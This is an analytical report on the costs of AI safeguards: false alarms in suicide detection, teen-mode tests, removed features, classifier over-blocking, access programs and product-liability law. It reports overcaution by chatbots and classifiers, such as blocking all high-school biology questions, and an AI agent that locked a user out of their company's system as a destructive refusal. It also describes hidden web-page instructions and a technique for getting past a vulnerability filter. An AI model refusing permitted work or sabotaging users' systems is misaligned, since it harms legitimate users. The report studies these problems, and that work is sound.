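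The 1,500 dangerous conversations match OpenAI's 0.15%, although OpenAI counted users over a week, not conversations. Possible signs of psychosis or mania are rarer still. OpenAI estimates that they appear in 0.01% of messages, and warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. In a million messages, the same hypothetical detector would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

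Briefly reports that a lawsuit against OpenAI claims its technology can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. A detector that never flagged anything would score higher, because it would be correct on 99.85% of the million conversations in the example. Even if OpenAI's technology were 99.8% accurate on dangerous and harmless conversations separately, it would raise 1,497 true alarms and 1,997 false ones. Anthropic's refusal rate of at most 0.075% is more informative because it covers only harmless messages. A detector with that error rate would raise about 750 false alarms in the example, though it might do worse on real conversations than on test messages.

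A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a slower model or a human reviewer keeps 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 1,282 true alarms and 499 false ones remain, so 72% are real. The second check would also miss 68 real cases, on top of the original 150. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but a convincing suicide scene in a novel might cause a false alarm in both.

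How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Before the second check, there are 7.4 false alarms for every true one, so a response does more good than harm only if it helps each person in danger more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts each person who isn't. A helpline banner probably meets that standard because most people can ignore it, but a police visit may not. After the second check, the benefit to each person in danger needs to be only about 0.4 times the harm to each person who isn't.

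Even when an alert correctly identifies someone at risk of suicide, that person would usually have survived without it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether an alert saved a life. To find out whether alerts save lives, a company would have to follow a very large number of people and compare them with similar people who had received a different response.

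### How chatbots answer questions about suicide

In August 2025, researchers at RAND, a US research organization, published a comparison of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), the chatbots generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions, such as requests for specific instructions, but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still harm people. Gemini was also overcautious and was reluctant to answer even low-risk questions, which could come from a student or a worried relative.

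Stamatis and colleagues later asked three newer OpenAI models and Ash the same questions, 100 times each. The table shows how often GPT-5 and Ash answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating of the risk | GPT-5 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 0.2% |

Ash avoided nearly all the high-risk questions, but it also avoided most of the harmless ones. GPT-5 distinguished between them much better, although it answered a third of the high-risk questions. In one medium-risk question, a person with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, and a direct answer might be what that person needs. An indirect reply can also be kind and useful, but this test did not measure that.

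The paper's summary nevertheless counts direct answers as "enabling or harmful content", with rates of up to 11.27% for Ash and 54.4% for the OpenAI models. These are the averages for Ash and GPT-5 over all 30 questions, so not answering the harmless ones improves Ash's score. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The same researchers examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had agreed to share them. A language model searched for signs of suicide or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed cases that it had flagged but Ash's detector had not. They found no suicidal user who had not received crisis resources, but they did find three mentions of self-harm that had not prompted any. This is good evidence that Ash misses few people, though the language model may have missed some cases too. The psychologists did not review cases that only Ash's detector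 had flagged, so the study does not show how many banners were false alarms.

General-purpose chatbots are less consistent. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested five models on 2,046 messages about crises such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm and drug withdrawal. Several responded well when the danger was explicit, but all five handled indirect signs poorly, relied on formulaic replies and often misread the user's situation. Harmful replies were very rare from GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 but much more common from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast, which suggests that the developers of those three models could have prevented many of these replies. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) similarly found that chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but were still unsafe for teenagers with other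 mental health problems.

OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That estimate measures the quality of the replies and does not show whether the people who received them were safer. OpenAI also built some of its tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the results can make a chatbot look worse than it is in normal use. The company says the error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic.

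Detecting self-harm content also does not help users if the system does not respond to it. Fortune (2025) describes a wrongful death lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages in the conversations as self-harm content. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. That October, Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by its Youth AI Safety Institute. The assessment draws on more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. Common Sense Media advises families on digital media and receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies.

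To test the parental alerts, the Institute's staff created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls were active. The company had told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it has since added this to its help pages. The Institute says it had linked some, but not all, of the accounts for longer than that.

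Four alerts arrived on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis message and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The Institute concludes that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious a single message is. But the older accounts had also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's explanation fits much of the evidence too. Testers could test the two explanations against each other by linking a new account a day before its first conversation.

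If alerts do depend on history, OpenAI may be avoiding false alarms but missing the first time a teenager seeks help. The experiment cannot show whether avoiding false alarms justifies missing those cases, because every new account belonged to an invented teenager in crisis. Measuring false alarms would require accounts for teenagers who are not in danger, such as a student writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*.

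The Institute also compared ChatGPT's replies before and after the launch. Three psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

| What the reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
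| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes for the Institute that the safety net "got thinner", and wants ChatGPT limited to adults until OpenAI fixes it. The test results are more mixed. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies included some resource both before and after the launch, but the share with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. That share fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%. Replies mentioned trusted adults more often, and the clinicians thought much of the advice was sound. Teenagers might be more likely to talk to a trusted adult than to call a hotline, but the Institute could not test this without real teenagers.

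A drop in follow-up questions is harder to defend. Before the launch, nearly all replies to these prompts contained a question, often about safety, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterward, 13% did. Without the answers, ChatGPT has less information for telling an emergency from an ordinary bad day, so it is more likely to miss an emergency or to treat a bad day as one. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so teen mode may not have caused any of these differences.

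The Institute did find some excessive caution. None of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided one for 27 of them. The Institute worries that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals will stop reading them. This is plausible, but the tests did not measure whether teenagers do.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story, nearly half the teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the reminders work, but the figure overstates their effect because some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway. A fair test would withhold the reminder from a random group of teenagers and compare them with those who saw it. The Institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single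 chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions that they split across several chats.

### Guessing a user's age

The teen protections apply to a teenager who has registered as an adult only if age prediction works. The Institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually told ChatGPT that they were 13. Its replies acknowledged the stated age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

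A one-week test may be too short, since OpenAI's system also considers how long an account has existed and how people use it over time. But a teenager could have many dangerous conversations in a week. Switching accounts whenever someone states an age would be faster, but it would also switch the accounts of adults who are joking or writing dialogue for a 13-year-old character.

Age prediction can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and resented having to give more personal information to get out. These complaints show that the errors happen, but not how often. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users, misclassifying even 1% of them would put nine million adults in teen mode.

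The harm to most of them is probably modest, because they can restore their access with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI does not receive the document itself. It also lets some adults verify their age in advance, and then stops running age prediction on their accounts. The harm is likely to be greater for an adult who has no identity document or is afraid to share one, particularly if they want to discuss a subject that teen mode restricts.

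### Who counts each kind of error

Most of this research counts the people whom safeguards miss. It pays much less attention to false alarms and excessive caution.

| Source | Missed danger | False alarms or excessive caution |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Answers to risky questions | Reluctance to answer low-risk questions |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Real users at risk who got no crisis resources | Direct answers to low-risk test questions |
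| Youth AI Safety Institute | Missing alerts and referrals, undetected minors | Unneeded resources for 30 ADHD prompts |
| OpenAI | Replies that fell short of its standards | Users' preferences in everyday chats |
| Anthropic | Inappropriate replies in tests | Refusals of harmless test messages |

In OpenAI's internal testing on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with its safety summaries and replies written without them. That is reassuring only about the average user. None of the figures in the right-hand column gives the share of alarms among real users that were false. Companies are in the best position to measure this because they can review a random sample of the conversations their detectors flag.

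### People whom a correct alarm can hurt

Some people are worse off even when the detector correctly flags them. A person who admits to suicidal thoughts and receives only a phone number may feel dismissed. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off such a conversation is in effect abandoning the user and may itself cause harm. People who had been suicidal also told them that some avoid helplines because they fear being held in a hospital against their will, so a hotline number does little for those users.

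This evidence consists of expert opinion, personal accounts and an inference from the formulaic replies that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment found refusals frustrating, but they were playing a role and were not in crisis. A company could learn more from a trial in which every user at risk sees the hotline and a random half also get a longer supportive conversation. It could then ask both groups whether they had contacted anyone.

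The danger of parental alerts is inferred from how the system works. One of the Institute's invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, is suicidal and lives with an abusive father. Her mother is dead. One tester warned in a message that contacting "my dad" would get the teenager killed. The Institute still counted the missing alert as a failure, as it did for the other three characters. It also praised mental health apps for teenagers that phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, though such a call might be the most dangerous response for Amara.

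Suppose all the conversations in the earlier example were with teenagers, and 5% of those in real danger had a parent who would make things worse. A detector that caught 90% of the teenagers in danger would send about 68 harmful alerts, and a perfect detector would send 75. The additional alerts might still be worth sending for the sake of the other teenagers.

A teenager has some protection because they can refuse to link accounts or remove the link later. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI tells parents when the link is removed, so a teenager who is afraid of a parent may not dare to remove it. The Institute also recorded ChatGPT telling a teenager that it would not contact their parents, although parental notifications were on. A teenager who believes this cannot make an informed choice about what to reveal.

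OpenAI says it limits the information in the alerts, which protects some of the teenager's privacy. But the alerts the Institute received included the subject of the conversation, and that alone could make an abusive parent react badly. They didn't include when the conversation happened, which makes them less useful to a caring parent. Axios reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to let people add trusted contacts, which could give a teenager an alternative to a parent. Reviewers could also check for signs of abuse at home before they contact anyone.

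The evidence on unwanted police checks comes from helplines. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some helplines call the police if they think a person is in immediate danger. People they consulted said these visits can go badly, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. A chatbot company that calls emergency services could reasonably expect similar problems, and it would usually know less than a counselor who has spoken to the person. The company could publish how often it makes these calls, how many of the people were in danger, and how many visits ended in injury or an involuntary hospital stay.

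## Removing features and restricting access: studies of the users who lost them

A company that doubts its detectors can remove a feature for everyone or limit it to approved users. It then no longer has to tell dangerous conversations from harmless ones, but people who were using it safely lose access too.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion. Roughly half of its users have treated the companion as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions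 that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

Replika did put minors at risk. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), an analysis of users' complaints about Replika, includes one from a user whose companion kept sexualizing them after they had said they were a minor. A reliable age check would have protected such users without restricting adults. But the Italian authority had given the company 20 days to comply, which may explain why it did not rely on age checks.

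De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone.

| | Before the removal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

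The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the increase.

The evidence of damage to users' mental health is weaker. At the earlier rate, about 13 of the later posts would have contained mental health terms, but about 50 more than that did. The list of terms included "I feel alone" as well as "I want to die", so it counted posts about ordinary loneliness along with posts about suicidal thoughts. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly described the writer's struggles, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide hotlines. But nobody diagnosed these users or followed them up, so the posts show distress and anger but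 not how many people became ill.

The posts came from 3,784 people, about 0.15% of Replika's 2.5 million active users. People relieved by the change, or who had never used the feature, had less reason to post. The same researchers' surveys also relied on volunteers from Replika's online communities. In one, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Replika averaged 64, below a pet at 75 but well above a favorite brand at 47. Grief set Replika apart more than disappointment did, since users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favorite app.

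De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that either made their companion cold or left it unchanged. Among users who imagined a cold companion, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when they could not undo the update and 39 when they could. It averaged 8 among users who imagined an unchanged companion and were told nothing about undoing the update. The option to restore the old version therefore removed only about a quarter of the expected mourning that the cold update added, and a company can offer that option only to people for whom the old version is safe enough.

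### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after giving them 27 days' notice and shortening their daily limit in stages. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users. The company told Fortune that it was building other ways for teenagers to use its characters, such as making videos and stories. Those might satisfy teenagers who used the app for fun, but they are a poor substitute for talking to a character about a bad day.

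The company justified the ban more by uncertainty than by measured harm. Its announcement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*, cited questions people had raised about how teenagers "do, and should, interact with this new technology". Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban, while others asked how the company would verify ages. A teenager who passes as an adult can still use the chat, but without the protections meant for minors.

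These reports date from the announcement, so they cannot show what the two million did next. Some may have slept more or spent more time with friends, and others may have moved to a service with weaker safeguards. Researchers could compare users just under 18, who lost the chats, with users just over 18, who kept them. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a difference that appeared in December 2025 would probably be due to the ban.

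### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But companies routinely replace old models, so it is hard to say how far the retirement was a safeguard.

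In September 2025, between the two removals, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort could lose it when they were upset. Notice and GPT-4o's temporary return gave users time to adapt, but the company's tone did not always help. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and a staff member later posted that they hoped the model would die soon.

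Some users described something like grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". Attachment was only part of the backlash. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found attachment to the model in 402 of them (27%). Only 93 posts expressed both attachment and dependence on the model for work. Other users complained that OpenAI had disrupted a way of working they had carefully tuned or had taken away their choice of tool.

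That mixture matters because critics can dismiss grief more easily than the loss of a tool. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest as a grief reaction that attachment theory can explain, not a rational judgment about what the new model could do. It notes that nobody had measured whether the newer models were colder, and concludes that empathy had not changed. Even if that is right, a translator or novelist whose prompts stopped working has lost a useful tool, and empathy scores do not measure that loss.

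Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and had a language model sort them by theme, reason and demand. This collection is much larger, but nearly all the people who use that hashtag want the model back. Even if every post came from a different person, the writers would be only about 0.007% of ChatGPT's 900 million users. The safety argument depends on people who had relied on GPT-4o too heavily and were better off without it, and they would have little reason to post under #keep4o.

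OpenAI could have used the two weeks' notice to study how losing GPT-4o affected its heaviest users. It could have given a random sample of them a standard depression questionnaire, let half keep the model for an extra month, and repeated the questionnaire with everyone during that month. The study would have counted people who improved as well as people who got worse.

### Blocks that also stop defenders and researchers

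Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity and biology classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. This "safety margin" catches dangerous requests that narrower classifiers might miss. It also makes the classifiers harder to defeat, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

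The margin can grow for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous a request is. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that it was supposed to leave alone. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic, which could not check nationalities quickly, shut it off for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, and admitted that this would interrupt more routine coding and debugging.

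*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from before the August 2026 update, shows how wide the margin was in biology. It used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight academic subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
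| High school math, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered all 120 questions. Fable blocked a question about why natural selection favors tall giraffes. Its overall block rate of 36% means little, because it depends on which subjects the tester picked, but blocking 15 out of 15 high school biology questions is a clear result even in a small test. If the true block rate for that subject were below 78%, 15 blocks in a row would have been very unlikely. The computer security result is less reassuring than it looks, because the questions tested textbook knowledge, while defenders need help with real code and real attacks.

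Anthropic's later figures describe changes more than error rates. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter in the company's coding tool, partly because a policy change let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) says the filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic also found that a smaller model, Sonnet 5, refused malicious requests much more reliably in coding tests, but over-refusal increased too.

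Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a science test, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The average gaps are small because most of the tasks have nothing to do with hacking or biology, but nearly all of a virologist's tasks might.

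Some of the blocked biology work really is dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from the study of toxic snake venom. A classifier that has only the text of a request cannot distinguish a vaccine developer from someone who copied the developer's question.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the strict filters much as Anthropic does, arguing that without them users would have had the older Opus model all the time instead of about 5% of the time. That is a good argument for most users, but biologists were getting Opus for almost all their work even with the filters.

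### How approved access works

When a request does not reveal its purpose, a company can ask who is making it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most cybersecurity questions flagged in Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8, and most flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Approved users can ask Mythos 5.2 the same questions, and its filters allow more.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Penetration testers and people who develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness) need at least the second.

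| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None |

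An individual verifies their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its registration details and confirms that it follows certain security rules, which become stricter at higher levels. For example, the keys that connect its software to Claude must expire within seven days, so a stolen key cannot be used for long. The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do so that it can look for misuse, whereas NHTSA had no record of how owners used their air bag switches.

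Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake, and the program leaves the biology filters in place. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and applicants who qualify only for a lower level receive that level.

### Who is likely to be left out

Independent researchers with a paid plan can get Defense Access, which covers much of the work of finding and reporting flaws. They cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, because only organizations may apply.

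Small firms can apply, but established firms can more easily prove that they qualify. A testing firm qualifies if it has a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates, which rules out a new firm or a consultant who works alone. Approval covers only a company's own systems, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval for each service it sells. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new center of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. A firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to a competitor that already has it.

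People in poorer countries have less money to meet the same costs, and sometimes face a barrier they can't remove. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment among the possible reasons for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the technology or force the applicant to share it. These concerns are sensible, but a careful security team at a hospital could be refused because of what its government might do, and its patients would be no less exposed to attack. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations and said it was working with the government to include others.

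In biology, institutions have a similar advantage. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced cheaper plans for laboratories in August 2026, but applicants must lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution. Those who qualified still had to use Opus models for biology and chemistry, although Anthropic had by then enrolled the first participants in a separate program that gives life scientists access to Mythos.

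Companies can also let people benefit from a model without giving them access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security and said business customers could scan their code with Mythos through a separate product. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about an earlier access program, promised priority to people who maintain critical open-source software. A small company that depends on such software becomes safer when someone else repairs it, even if the company could not have passed an access review.

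The application rules show who faces the most obstacles, but not how many legitimate users apply unsuccessfully or never apply. Anthropic could publish the numbers of applications, approvals and refusals by country and size of organization. To learn about those who never apply, it would also need to survey non-applicants whose work its filters had blocked.

### Refusals that damage the user's own system

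Many AI models now work as agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer, so they can do more than decline a task they object to. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) uses as its main example an AI system that locked someone out of their company's system for more than 24 hours.

hadad accepts that agents should refuse some tasks, but argues that an agent should then simply stop and tell the user. The company that runs it can close the account or, in severe cases, contact the authorities. Those decisions belong to the company because an agent may have misunderstood the situation. Suppose an agent is doing routine maintenance on a hospital's medical records when a cybersecurity filter triggers by mistake. If the agent stops, the maintenance is late. If it locks the records to prevent an imagined attack, doctors lose them in the middle of treating patients. Developers also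 train models to hold firm when users argue with a refusal, so the hospital might struggle to talk the agent out of it.

Attackers could exploit this behavior too. Someone who wanted to shut down a business could plant a file that made its staff look like criminals, leading the agent to lock its systems. Real criminals can run an agent in an isolated environment where it has nothing important to lock, so most of the damage would fall on legitimate users. hadad's last concern is that a model that learns in training to sabotage people it disapproves of may do so in situations its developers never intended.

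The argument is based on one reported incident and several plausible scenarios, which give little indication of how often such refusals happen. But the case for stopping holds even if they are rare, because locking a user's system offers little extra protection to offset the damage.

hadad also counts switching to a weaker model as a destructive refusal when an attacker causes the switch. An agent may read a web page containing hidden instructions, and if these mention hacking, the filter may hand the task to an older model that is easier to fool. Anthropic's tests give this some support, since Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, resisted hidden instructions better than any earlier Claude model on one outside benchmark. For someone asking about a blood test, though, an answer from a weaker model is better than none. A company could keep the switch for ordinary conversations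 and have agents pause when they are reading untrusted material.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it quits halfway through moving a database, it may leave the database unusable. In the outside test of Fable, a block produced an error that could halt a larger job. A safer design would check for forbidden work before the agent starts, save the agent's progress along the way, and leave the system in a state where a person can continue the job.

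## What law and regulators require when a safeguard causes harm

In the United States, someone injured by a product can sue its manufacturer, mostly under state law, so courts have had to decide whether a manufacturer is liable for a safety device that helped most people but hurt the person suing. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some US states have since written rules for AI and online platforms, and some of those rules cover only the people a safeguard fails to protect.

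### Two air bag cases

The two main grounds for holding a manufacturer liable for a bad design are strict liability and negligence. In a strict liability claim, the jury judges the product itself, often with a risk-utility test that compares the design's dangers with its benefits. A negligence claim depends on whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. In *Connelly v. Hyundai Motor Company* (2003), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a case in which a jury had reached opposite answers on these two claims about the same air bag.

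In September 1996, five-year-old Eduardo Cabrera was riding in the front of his parents' Hyundai Sonata in New Hampshire when another car pushed it into a light pole. The air bag opened when he was three to ten inches away, hit him under the chin and killed him. A jury cleared Hyundai of strict liability but found it negligent. Hyundai appealed, arguing that the verdicts contradicted each other.

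The First Circuit let the jury's verdicts on strict liability and negligence stand. For strict liability, the trial judge had told jurors to weigh the air bag's danger against its usefulness to "the public as a whole". For negligence, they had to decide whether Hyundai had taken reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk to occupants. The jurors could have concluded that the air bag saved many more people than it killed, but that Hyundai should have used a gentler one. An expert had testified that the inflator was needlessly forceful and that other 1995 cars had gentler air bags.

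The hypothetical device described at the beginning was also better than no device but worse than one that switched off for children. In many states, the risk-utility test already includes a comparison with safer designs, so strict liability and negligence usually lead to the same verdict.

Hyundai also blamed the death on Eduardo's failure to wear a seat belt. The court held that this was irrelevant to whether the design was negligent, because the jury had to judge the design as of the sale in 1995, a year before the crash. Hyundai could point out that the car had belts, but it also had to design for uses it could reasonably foresee. In 1997, by contrast, NHTSA accepted a greater risk to unbelted adults, partly because they could have buckled up.

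In *Quintana-Ruiz v. Hyundai Motor Corporation* (2002), the First Circuit overturned a Puerto Rico jury's $400,000 award to Ines Reyes-Quintana. She was 15 when she raised her hand to brace herself and the air bag broke her arm and wrist in four places. The court ruled against her even though Puerto Rico, like California, makes the manufacturer prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks. The burden falls on manufacturers because they have most of the technical evidence.

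Her lawyer had told jurors that the only question was whether she would have been hurt less without the air bag. The court rejected this test of counterfactual harm to one person. Anyone who sues has already been injured, so the risk to that person is 100% and will almost always outweigh the benefit. Jurors should have considered all front passengers, belted and unbelted. Hyundai's experts testified that a fifth of severe injuries happen in crashes that change a car's speed by 15 mph or less, so the air bag was useful in a crash like hers.

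Reyes-Quintana had no design expert. Her lawyer suggested only one alternative, an air bag that opened at a higher crash speed, and Hyundai's experts said that design would leave other people unprotected. Eduardo's estate, by contrast, had evidence that gentler air bags were already on sale.

A person hurt by an AI refusal would need evidence that a better filter was possible. They could cite a comparison like the one in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, where Qwen 2.5 refused far fewer harmless requests than Llama 3, although both rarely answered harmful ones. They would still have to prove that the refusal caused the injury. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product under product liability law. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does treat software as a product, but it covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

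### Warnings, and drugs that suit only some patients

Manufacturers must also give reasonable warnings about risks they can foresee. Reyes-Quintana could not argue that the air bag warnings were inadequate, because federal rules specified them and the trial judge held that those rules overrode state law. A vague federal label could therefore leave parents uninformed and still protect the carmaker from such a claim.

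The most useful warning about an AI filter is often that something is missing from the answer. Users get part of this warning from Anthropic's notice that a weaker model has taken over, but not from the vague answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

US law treats prescription drugs separately, many of which help some patients and harm others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) summarizes the law, and courts may choose to follow it. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers, knowing the risks and benefits, would not prescribe it "for any class of patients". Suppose a drug helps 1,000 people with a rare disease but would harm 9,000 people with a common one. Its design is not defective, because doctors can give it to the 1,000 and not to the rest. The manufacturer must still warn the doctors, or warn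 patients directly if it has reason to know that doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

In *Drug Designs Are Different*, Henderson and Twerski (2001) defend this rule, which they helped write. A court can condemn an ordinary product's design, even if some users rationally prefer it, when an alternative would make users safer overall. They think doing this with drugs would be unfair, because patients who need a drug would lose it to protect other patients from doctors who prescribe it carelessly.

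The lawyer George Conk objects that section 6(c) gives manufacturers too little reason to develop safer drugs. He points to people with hemophilia who caught hepatitis from contaminated blood products before manufacturers began heat-treating the products. Henderson and Twerski answer that courts let these patients argue that safer products had been possible, and that the patients lost because they could not prove it. They add that a plaintiff may compare a drug with others already on the market, but not with one that nobody has developed, because a court cannot tell whether the Food and Drug Administration would have approved it. Many courts have not been persuaded, and Bexis (2011), a blog on drug and device law, lists several that refused to apply section 6(c) to drugs.

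First-generation air bags would easily have passed the legal test for prescription drugs, because they were good for adults. But that test makes sense only if someone competent decides who gets the product, and no doctor decides who sits in front of an air bag. The nearest equivalent was a pickup driver with an off switch, and those drivers often left the air bag on for children. Approved access to Mythos is closer to a prescription, because Anthropic checks who is applying and why. Nobody screens the users of a chatbot that is open to everyone, so its developer has a weaker excuse for a design that suits only some of them.

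### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

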